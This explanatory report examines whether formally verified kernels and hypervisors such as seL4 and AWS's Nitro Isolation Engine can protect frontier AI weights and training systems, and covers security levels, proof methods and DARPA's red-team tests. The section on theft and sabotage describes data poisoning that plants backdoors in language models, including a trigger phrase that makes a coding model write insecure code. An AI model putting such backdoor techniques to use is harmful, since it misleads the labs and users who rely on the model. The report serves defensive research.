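# Can formally verified software protect frontier AI model weights and training infrastructure?

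## What does an AI lab need to protect, and what is formally verified software?

Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as a precise written specification requires, and a computer program has checked each step of that proof. Engineers have mostly used formal verification where mistakes have serious consequences, as in railway signalling, aircraft and cryptography. Security researchers now propose using it in the data centres of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The proofs would cover the software around a model, such as operating systems, gateways and key stores, but not how the model itself behaves.

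### What a lab holds, and where it sits

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Training sets the weights. A program runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, computes a small correction for each weight (together, the corrections are called gradients), and repeats this many times. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

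Anyone who copies a model's weights needs little else to run it, which is why the research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), chose them as the first thing to defend. The weights contain the result of all the computing, data and ideas that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a trained model.

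*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into zones for storage, computing, access and management. Training starts in storage, which holds the raw data. Machines in the computing zone turn the data into tokens and feed them to accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. While training runs, the data, the weights and the gradients all sit in fast memory packaged with those chips, and the chips constantly exchange gradients over a high-speed network. At this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the job repeatedly saves snapshots to storage, called checkpoints, from which it can resume. Each checkpoint is another copy of the partly trained model, and the last ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

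During inference the weights move from storage into accelerator memory, and the chips read them repeatedly to produce tokens. Users' requests come in through a gateway in the access zone. The management zone schedules jobs, configures machines and keeps logs. It may never hold the weights, but an intruder there can reconfigure the machines that do. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators can use to restart the server or replace its firmware (the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system).

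A lab also needs to protect its encryption and signing keys, which are easy to overlook because they are so small. Encryption keys protect the weights in storage, but chips cannot compute on encrypted numbers fast enough for inference, so the weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere, and their security depends heavily on who can obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a lab's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, and edits one policy so that the key service will decrypt them. Signing keys authenticate software, so an attacker who steals one can pass off an altered program or firmware update as genuine. The lab also needs to protect its training code, which mixes its own work with large open-source libraries such as PyTorch.

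Not all of this stays in the data centre. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people working on the highest level of AI security. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, she said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. The ideas behind a model leak even more easily. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation can be enough to give one away, and proofs about a server can't prevent that. Weights are better suited to technical protection because they are enormous, a lab can keep them in a few places, and most people who use a model never need to read the file itself.

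### Theft and sabotage

A thief needs to copy the weights only once, by any route, and the lab cannot recall the file even if it notices the theft the next morning. Safety training offers little protection after a theft because, as Thiergart notes, whoever holds the weights can remove it.

Sabotage is the deliberate corruption of a training run, its code, its data or the resulting model. It works only if the change goes undetected. If the lab finds the change in time and knows which checkpoint is clean, it can go back to that checkpoint and lose some weeks of work. The saboteur therefore has to get into the lab's systems, or get something into them, and then stay hidden through training, testing and perhaps months of use.

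Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish degrading a model from planting hidden behaviour in it, such as making a coding model write insecure code only when it sees a certain phrase. They call the first sabotage and the second subversion, though sabotage in the wider sense covers both. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents. Because labs collect public web pages and code for training, an attacker could place such documents there without breaking into any system.

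Banerjee and Aarne think degraded performance is relatively easy to catch with ordinary capability tests. Thiergart expects covert sabotage with a gradual effect to be very hard to detect, and she seems to be right about subtle cases. A test cannot show how strong a model would have been without interference, and sabotage that slows a model's learning by a few per cent looks a lot like a research idea that didn't work out.

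Theft and sabotage call for different theorems. To guard against theft, one wants to prove that information about the weights leaves only by permitted routes, and to guard against sabotage, that only authorised steps change the code, data or weights. A system can have either property without the other.

### Five kinds of attacker

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and now call the levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights, but the older names remain common.

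| Level | Comparable effort by the attacker | Example of attacker | A measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working opportunistically | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through an interface that hinders copying |
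| SL4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading state | Weights on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

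The insider in the SL3 row has far less money than a criminal syndicate but far more access. RAND groups the two because defending against them costs about the same, though the defences differ. SL4 differs largely in frequency and infrastructure, because the leading states can run operations of that size more than 100 times a year. The dollar figures date from 2024 and describe human teams. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, predicts that AI models will strengthen poorly resourced attackers, so $10,000 may come to buy capabilities that the table places a row or two further down. The rows are therefore safer to read as amounts of skill and effort than as prices.

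The definition of SL5 is modest because nobody can test a defence directly against a billion-dollar operation. It requires only a system that one could plausibly claim would thwart most such operations. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. The levels cover only theft, as does RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack model weights. RAND set integrity aside, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering.

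Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Since then a draft SL5 standard has appeared, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes inference-only SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technology. The design relies on formal methods for its critical parts and on data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It also requires fixed software and tightly limited connections. The facilities are still only a plan, and RAND recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes.

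### A proof about one small function

A small example shows what a proof adds. Suppose a function copies an incoming message into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a longer message overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who picks the extra bytes carefully can often make the machine run instructions the attacker chose. This mistake is called a buffer overflow, and programmers have been making it for half a century.

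The specification comes first. Call the message's length n. Assume that the buffer really has 64 writable bytes, that the message has n readable ones, and that the two do not overlap. Then:

- if n ≤ 64, the function ends with buffer[i] = message[i] for every i from 0 up to n − 1, and reports success;
- if n > 64, it reports an error and copies nothing;
- in both cases, no other byte of the caller's memory changes.

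Now suppose the programmer adds a length check and tests the function with messages of 0, 1, 63, 64, 65 and 1,000 bytes. All six tests pass, which shows only that the function handled those six messages correctly. The programmer can't test every message, because there are 2^512 (about 10^154) different messages of 64 bytes alone. Most of those behave alike, but the tests can miss an unusual case that causes a failure. For example, suppose the program stores the length n as a signed number, which can be negative, and an attacker sends a message whose header gives its length as −1. The message passes the check because −1 is not greater than 64. But the copying loop treats lengths as unsigned, so on a 64-bit machine −1 becomes 2^64 − 1, and the function starts to write far past the end of the buffer.

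A proof leaves n unknown and reasons about all its values at once. The loop copies byte i and then adds one to i, starting from zero. The person writing the proof supplies an invariant, a statement that must hold before every pass:

0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64, the first i bytes have been copied, and nothing else has changed.

Before the first pass, i is 0, nothing has been written, and the length check guarantees n ≤ 64, so the invariant holds. If it holds before some pass and the loop has not finished, then i < n ≤ 64, so the next write lands inside the buffer and the invariant holds for i + 1. The loop stops when i = n, where the invariant is the first clause of the specification. For n > 64, the check returns an error before the loop begins. With the signed length, the proof fails at the start because the check establishes only that the signed number is at most 64, which does not imply that the unsigned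 number in the loop is at most 64. The bug therefore shows up as a step that cannot be proved, even if nobody had considered a length of −1.

People make mistakes in proofs too, so they write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean that checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. The finished proof covers inputs of every length and content, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

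The proof also rests on assumptions. It covers the source code, but the processor runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. If the compiler has a bug, or an attacker has tampered with it, the program that runs may not match the one in the proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the same problem for code that handles decrypted weights, where auditing the source provides no assurance about the compiled file. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual specifies, that memory keeps what the program wrote there, and that no other program or device changes the buffer during the copy. Finally, the calling code must meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply if the caller passes a 32-byte buffer.

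A subtler gap can exist in the specification itself. After a 10-byte message, the other 54 bytes of the buffer still hold whatever the previous message left there. If later code sends out the whole buffer, the old message leaks, even though the proof still holds. Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar leak in data centres, where an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared between jobs and the next customer can read what remains. Another clause in the specification would address this, but someone has to anticipate the problem to include it.

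### From one function to a data centre

A security claim's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For the copying function, it includes the compiler, the processor, the memory, the proof assistant's checker and the calling code. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on these things, whether or not anyone has examined them. The verification boundary separates the code that a proof covers from the code that people take on trust. When a supplier describes a product as formally verified, it is useful to ask which code the proof covers and which property it establishes about that code.

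An AI data centre runs far too much software to verify all of it like the copying function. The hope is that a small verified component can confine the large unverified rest. The natural place to start is the operating system's kernel, because it is the core program that controls the hardware and determines which memory other programs can access. A hypervisor does a similar job one layer down, running several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on one physical computer and keeping them apart. An attacker who breaks out of one virtual machine, a danger that Guo and Tomlinson list for shared AI hardware, could reach the weights in a neighbouring one. A separation kernel is a minimal kernel that only keeps compartments apart. The usual specification for isolation is noninterference, which requires that nothing one compartment does or holds in secret affects what another can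 observe.

Confidential computing instead relies on the processor to encrypt and isolate a workload's memory, so that not even the hypervisor or the machine's operator can read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Confidential computing removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base for secrecy, but makes the lab more dependent on the chip and its manufacturer.

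A lab uses attestation to check what software is running in an enclave before sending secrets to it. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about the software it has loaded. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it with a key rooted in the chip. The enclave sends the signed statement and a fresh public key to the key management system. That system checks the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts the key for the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt it. If the manufacturer's signing key leaks, an attacker can forge the statement and this protection fails.

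Formal verification can prove that a program has certain properties, but not that a machine is running that program rather than an altered version. A lab that wants to rely on a proof therefore also needs something like attestation, which identifies the program that is running. Attestation alone does not rule out bugs in that program.

All of this software treats the weights as bytes. The copying function handles 64 bytes of a backdoored model the same way as 64 bytes of a sound one, and a fully verified server would deliver a sabotaged model to its users without error. Proving things about the model itself would be a different task. As Banerjee and Aarne observe, developers write a conventional program's rules explicitly, while a model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody has a specification of good behaviour precise enough to use in a proof assistant.

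## What exactly has been proved about verified kernels and hypervisors?

Two pieces of isolation software, seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine, have both a detailed proof and substantial use outside research. Australian researchers verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, in 2009, and it now runs in drones, defence systems and electric cars. The Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart on the newest servers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS announced it in December 2025 and put it into general service in June 2026. Either could be the small verified component that confines the unverified software around an AI model.

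### A kernel small enough to verify

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only what has to run with full control of the hardware. It manages running programs, the memory each one can reach, the messages between them, processor time and interrupts. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. At the rule-of-thumb rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, the mainstream system has thousands of bugs.

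Size affects the effort of a proof even more than it affects the number of bugs. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into modules can reduce the effort, but the functions of a microkernel depend on one another too closely for that to help much.

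Programs on seL4 access objects through capabilities. A capability is a token, held by the kernel, that identifies one object (say, a page of memory or a communication channel) and the operations its owner may perform on it. A program without a capability for a page cannot read that page. Capabilities also govern the memory the kernel uses for its own records. A program that wants a new thread has to give the kernel some of its own memory for those records, so no program can deny memory to the others by making the kernel run out.

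### From specification to machine code

The central result, from Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, is that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification of what each kernel call does. Refinement means that everything the code can do is something the specification allows. To prove it, one defines a relation R between the states of the specification and the states of the code, shows that R holds at the start, and then shows that every step preserves it:

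if R(a, c) holds and the code can step from c to c′, then the specification can step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

For example, a specification might describe the threads waiting to run as a plain list, while the C code keeps them in records linked by pointers. R would require that following the pointers visits exactly the threads on the list, in the same order. Removing a thread is one step in the specification and several pointer updates in C. If the programmer forgets one of those updates, R no longer holds after the removal and the proof fails.

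Since every step preserves R, every run of the code matches some run of the specification. If the specification can never reach a bad state, neither can the code, so researchers can study the much simpler specification instead. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes C code that behaves as specified "and nothing more". This rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and several other classes of bug, because the specification does not include such behaviour.

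The C proof leaves open whether the compiler translates the code correctly. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the C language is ambiguous enough that GCC could interpret a line differently from the proof. The team checks GCC's output rather than GCC itself. Separate tools prove that the machine code behaves as the C proof assumes, a method called translation validation. If the compiler had a bug or a backdoor that changed the verified code's behaviour, this check should fail. The check relies partly on automatic solvers that offer somewhat less assurance than Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for the rest of the work, but it removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

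The first proof, from specification to C, took 11 person-years, according to Heiser. It ran to 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The total usually quoted is about 20 person-years, which includes the reusable frameworks the team also had to build. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that traditional high-assurance engineering costs at least as much and gives no guarantee, but that the expense is justified only for a component that many systems can reuse.

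### Proving that a secret stays secret

A kernel can match its specification and still leak data, as the copying function did with its stale bytes. The seL4 researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification, which also hold for the code because of the refinement proof. These theorems cover three properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to their resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation. Confidentiality is the hardest of the three to define.

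The difficulty is that no single run of a program shows whether it has leaked anything. If an observer sees the number 1, that might be a secret or it might be a constant. One has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret. Write s ~ t when an observer sees exactly the same things in states s and t. Noninterference is then the requirement that, for every pair of states and every operation:

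if s ~ t, and the operation takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ~ t′.

If this holds for each step, it holds for any number of steps. Two machines that look the same to the observer at the start will therefore continue to look the same, whatever secrets they contain, so the observer learns nothing about those secrets.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates the idea with two small machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which the observer can read, and a private one. With states written as (public, private), A starts at (0, 0) and B at (0, 1). Their public registers match, so A ~ B.

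The first example program sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1, and otherwise does nothing. A stays at (0, 0), while B moves to (1, 1). The public registers now differ, so the observer can work out what each private register held. The program breaks noninterference even though it never copies the secret anywhere, so searching the code for forbidden copying is not enough to rule out leaks.

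Another program adds the public register to the private one, and then adds 1 to the public register. It moves A to (1, 0) and B to (1, 1), which still look the same. The same holds for any two starting states with equal public values, because the new public value is always the old one plus 1, regardless of the private value. Information does flow from public to private in this program, but confidentiality only forbids flow from private to public.

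A third program could count down from the private number to zero and leave the public register unchanged. It would pass too, because states in this model contain no clock, but anyone who timed the program could estimate the number. The seL4 confidentiality proof also excludes timing.

Confidentiality also needs more care than other properties when a proof is extended from a specification to code. Suppose a specification allows an operation to put any value in the public register. Code that copies the private register there is a valid refinement, since the copied value is one of those allowed, but it reveals the private register's contents. The specification has to remove this choice of values wherever an observer could see the result.

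Strict noninterference would be useless in most real systems, because a virtual machine that holds secrets usually has to send something out. Designers therefore list permitted flows, which they call declassification. The weaker rule can be written by letting D(s) be the information that may leave in state s, and requiring s′ ~ t′ only when s ~ t and D(s) = D(t). An inference server's answers depend on the model's weights, so any theorem about such a server would have to exempt the answers, and would not rule out weights being hidden in them.

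### Where the seL4 theorems apply

These guarantees hold only if the system is configured correctly. The integrity theorem assumes that isolated components have no write access to one another. The confidentiality theorem applies only between security domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor under a dedicated scheduler. If an engineer gives a network driver a capability for the memory that holds the weights, the kernel will let the driver read them, as its specification requires. For some configurations, the seL4 developers have also verified an initialiser, a program that sets up the system to match a written description of what each component may access.

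The theorems also vary with the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements.

| Configuration | C matches specification | Machine code matches C | Integrity and confidentiality | Can host virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
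| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the proof down to machine code listed in the RISC-V row. The verification company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. That makes 64-bit Arm the strongest option for a server that runs virtual machines. A lab with ordinary Intel or AMD servers would be in the last row, with a correct kernel but no security theorems or verified support for virtual machines.

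Every configuration in the table also uses a single processor core. Server chips have dozens or hundreds of cores. Several cores can run kernel code at once, and the existing proofs do not cover the ways their operations can interleave. Work is under way on a version that runs a separate kernel on each core.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's developers publish their assumptions, which is one of the more useful things about the project. An auditor can concentrate on a short list instead of reading the whole kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these:

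- The hand-written assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in a sound initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations.
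- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit writes to memory directly, or any device that does so behaves properly.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this to be false, so the theorem covers only the channels in the model.

The assumption about devices is a serious one for an AI server, because network cards, disks and accelerators all use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving device, or a driver that gives a device the wrong address, could overwrite the kernel. Many processors have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers it. The system's builder has to verify or trust the drivers for DMA devices.

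The proof is also weaker in its treatment of virtual memory. The kernel accesses memory through address translation that it controls, so a mistake there could invalidate the proof's model of memory. The developers identified conditions that prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them. But the proof assistant can't check whether they found all the necessary conditions, which remains a matter of human judgement.

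The record so far suggests that the developers drew the boundary of the proof in the right place. According to the seL4 Foundation's page on the proofs, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of code outside the proof. Those defects can still be serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a cache-handling fault that let some programs crash the whole kernel, even on verified 32-bit Arm configurations, because the proof assumed that cache handling was correct.

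### Why AWS took isolation out of its hypervisor

AWS, by contrast, already had a hypervisor in service, and its designers had not planned for a proof. The Nitro Hypervisor had isolated customers' virtual machines since 2017, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, which together were far more than anyone could verify.

The engineers separated decisions about virtual machines from the enforcement of isolation, an idea they borrowed from the computer scientist John Rushby, who introduced the term "separation kernel" in 1981. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each one gets and when to move one elsewhere. But it now runs with reduced privileges and has to send the Isolation Engine a request, known as a hypercall, for anything that touches a customer's memory or processor state. The engine checks each request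 before acting on it. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine controls the translation tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

Before the split, an attacker who used a bug to take over the large hypervisor could have mapped another virtual machine's memory into their own. Now the attacker can only request that mapping through a hypercall, which a correct engine will refuse. The hypervisor is therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base for isolation, although an attacker who controls it could presumably still disrupt the service.

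### How the Nitro proof works

AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a language whose compiler already rejects many memory errors. The engineers used only a subset called μRust, which leaves out features that make programs hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program is running). They then defined the meaning of each μRust construct in the logic of Isabelle/HOL so that they could prove theorems about the code.

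Each function has a contract. Its precondition describes the states in which other code may call the function, and its postcondition describes the state the function must leave behind. AWS proves total correctness, meaning that from any state that satisfies the precondition, the function finishes without an error and the postcondition then holds. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that issues a request to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make this request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and change nothing else. The formal version is much longer, partly because it must record every check the engine has already made by that point.

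AWS writes the contracts in separation logic, a notation for programs that work directly with memory. The formula p ↦ v means that the cell at address p holds the value v. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. The main benefit is a rule for leaving things out. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that code C, started where P holds, ends where Q holds. Then:

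if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

Here R can be any statement about the rest of memory. The copying function described earlier needed a separate clause requiring that no other byte changes, and separation logic builds that clause into the notation. If engineers prove that a hypercall correctly updates one virtual machine's table using only the memory that holds that table, they can conclude from the rule that every other machine's table stays the same.

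To prove that a function meets its contract, the tools work backwards from the postcondition to find the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the desired result. Consider a table with 64 slots, numbered 0 to 63, and code that adds 1 to an index i and then writes to slot i. The write is safe if i ≤ 63 after the addition, so i + 1 ≤ 63 must hold before it, and the weakest precondition is i ≤ 62. If the contract's precondition is only i ≤ 63, the engineers would have to prove that i ≤ 63 implies i ≤ 62. That is false when i is 63, so the failed proof exposes an off-by-one error. For real functions the formulas become enormous, and AWS wrote its own automation to handle them.

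Contracts at this level are too detailed for an argument about secrecy, so the engineers wrote a second, higher-level specification in which each hypercall is an indivisible step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. They proved noninterference for this specification, and also proved an integrity theorem: operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged. One requirement is that the engine wipe a customer's memory before anyone else can use it.

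The proof had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced it in December 2025, and 330,000 by the time the engine became generally available. Such a proof takes years to write, but Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check the roughly 250,000-line version in half an hour.

### What the Nitro proof leaves out

Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness for all of the engine's operations. AWS's later descriptions are narrower and more reliable. According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proof covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, those for turning a machine's processors on and off, and various utility calls. It also covers part of the handling of aborts, which occur when, for example, a program touches memory it may not use. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt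 controller. PCI is the standard connection for network cards and most accelerators, so an AI workload would make heavy use of the unverified PCI code.

According to the abstract, confidentiality holds "up to permitted declassification flows", so the guarantee weakens as more flows are permitted. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. They therefore don't protect against compiler bugs, as seL4 does by checking the machine code. Saidi refers readers to an AWS white paper for the complete scope and assumptions, and Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes that paper as open for public review.

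The engine must handle many cores, since each of AWS's Graviton5 chips has 192. Mulligan reports that AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks work. Locks make cores take turns with shared data. If a lock failed, two cores could change the same translation table at once. Amazon Science defers to a later article its explanation of how AWS reasons about the rest of the concurrent code.

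| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General microkernel | Isolation layer beneath a cloud hypervisor |
| Language | C | Restricted Rust |
| Size of proof | 200,000 lines at first, now over a million | 330,000 lines |
| Lowest level proved | Machine code on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, otherwise C | Rust source code |
| Security theorems | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Integrity, confidentiality |
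| Processor cores | One | Many, with separate proofs for the locks |
| Main gaps | Boot and assembly code, caches, DMA devices, timing | PCI devices, interrupt controller, some aborts, compiler |
| Access to code and proofs | Public since 2014 | AWS plans to let third parties inspect them |

Whether outsiders can check the proofs matters to a lab worried about state-level attackers. Anyone can download seL4, rerun its proofs and check whether its definition of "confidentiality" meets their needs. An AWS customer has to rely on Amazon's own description of its theorems until the planned inspections take place. Even then, the customer would need attestation to show that a particular server runs the inspected engine.

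## How did verified systems fare against professional attackers?

The best-documented test is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA hired a red team, professional attackers who test a system by trying to break into it, to attack the same vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. The red team took over the original vehicles easily and never took over the rebuilt ones, even when it started with full control of part of the onboard software. An online case study, DARPA's *HACMS*, says the system has "yet to be successfully hacked". The technical reports support a narrower version of that claim than most readers would assume.

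### The aircraft and the rules of attack

Researchers developed their methods on a hobby quadcopter. Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. For both aircraft, the avionics company Rockwell Collins led a team that included seL4's developers. The work cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 research group.

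Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme for DARPA, report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the red team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks to find a way in. It had no physical access, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one such attack can hit many vehicles at once. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that red-team members took part in design meetings, so they started with far more knowledge than most real attackers have.

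*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) mentions two other limits. Someone who steals an authorised operator's identity can command the aircraft, because the software treats every authorised command as legitimate. No software can stop an attacker from jamming the radio link.

In the first round, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They compromised the Little Bird helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA writes that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

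### What the engineers rebuilt

The programme had three phases of 18 months each. In Phase 1 the team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines by DARPA's count. Much of it was in Ivory, a new language whose rules exclude memory errors such as buffer overflows. The quadcopter also began to authenticate messages and drop any that did not come from its own ground station. The red team spent six weeks on this version and did not get in. The quadcopter was running a smaller operating system called eChronos, not yet seL4.

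In Phase 1, the engineers changed much less on the helicopter. They put seL4 underneath the existing mission software, which kept running on Linux inside a single virtual machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out that this step adds no security by itself, because an attacker who gets into the virtual machine still finds all the mission software there. Its purpose is to let engineers divide the software up later.

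They did that in Phase 2. The Little Bird has a flight computer, which keeps it stable and moves the controls, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. The engineers split the mission software into one part for flight commands and another for the camera. They also added a component that authenticates the ground station and another that checks whether the station may give a particular command. The old camera software and data recorder stayed on Linux, each in its own virtual machine. The quadcopter got a second computer and a similar layout. Its Linux machine could pass the rest of the system only the outlines of boxes around objects the camera had detected.

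The red team then received root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with an administrator's powers. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. After another six weeks, the red team had neither broken in remotely nor escaped from the partition. It destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight continued normally.

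In Phase 3, the project extended the work to the helicopter's flight computer and added a geofence, a component that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area even if other software commands it to leave. Some of the software on the final Little Bird was verified, some was rewritten, and some was only isolated, according to Cofer and colleagues and the project's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017).

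| Part of the final Little Bird | What the engineers did | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | Installed seL4 | Proofs for certain Arm processors, but the helicopter used an Intel one |
| Flight commands, authentication, authority checks | Wrote or rewrote them in Ivory | Protection from memory errors; automated checks on a model of the authority rules |
| Code connecting the components | Generated it from a model of the architecture | Mostly unverified generator, with proofs for some communication code |
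| Camera software and data recorder | Kept most of the old code, on Linux | Isolation only |
| Flight computer's operating system | Used VxWorks, a commercial product | No proof, but outsiders can reach it only through the mission computer |
| Flight control | Rewrote route-following and device interfaces in Ivory, kept the innermost control loop in C | Protection from memory errors in the rewritten parts |

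Even for the rewritten parts, less had been proved than the programme's summaries imply. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter free of memory errors. But according to Rockwell Collins, a formal proof that Ivory always produces memory-safe C was still in progress when the project ended. The quadcopter's code contained about 2,500 automatic checks for faults such as arithmetic overflow, and the developers still hoped to prove that none of them would fail.

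A buffer overflow also occurred during development. Two code generators used different sizes for the same buffer, so a function from one of them wrote 300 zeros into 67 bytes. Ivory's protection applied only within code that its own tools had generated. The program crashed, and the developers found the cause. The team spent more time debugging device drivers, which had no proofs, than anything else. One driver fault appeared only under heavy load, and the team fixed it two weeks before the Phase 2 demonstration.

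### The attack on a helicopter in flight

On 9 February 2017 the rebuilt Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Arizona for a test with two in-flight attacks. One came through a USB port used to record flight data. The red team used a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small and cheap computer, to imitate a keyboard and repeatedly type the command to stow the camera. This attack succeeded against the original software and ended the mission, but on the rebuilt helicopter the commands stayed inside the data recorder's virtual machine and never reached the camera.

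The other attack came from the camera's software. In one flight mode the helicopter circles the point the camera is aimed at, so "the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself", as Cofer explains in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Engineers altered the software to report a false point on a mountain outside the permitted area. Isolation could not prevent this, because the flight software was supposed to accept the camera's coordinates. The geofence stopped the attack by making the helicopter hover before it crossed the boundary.

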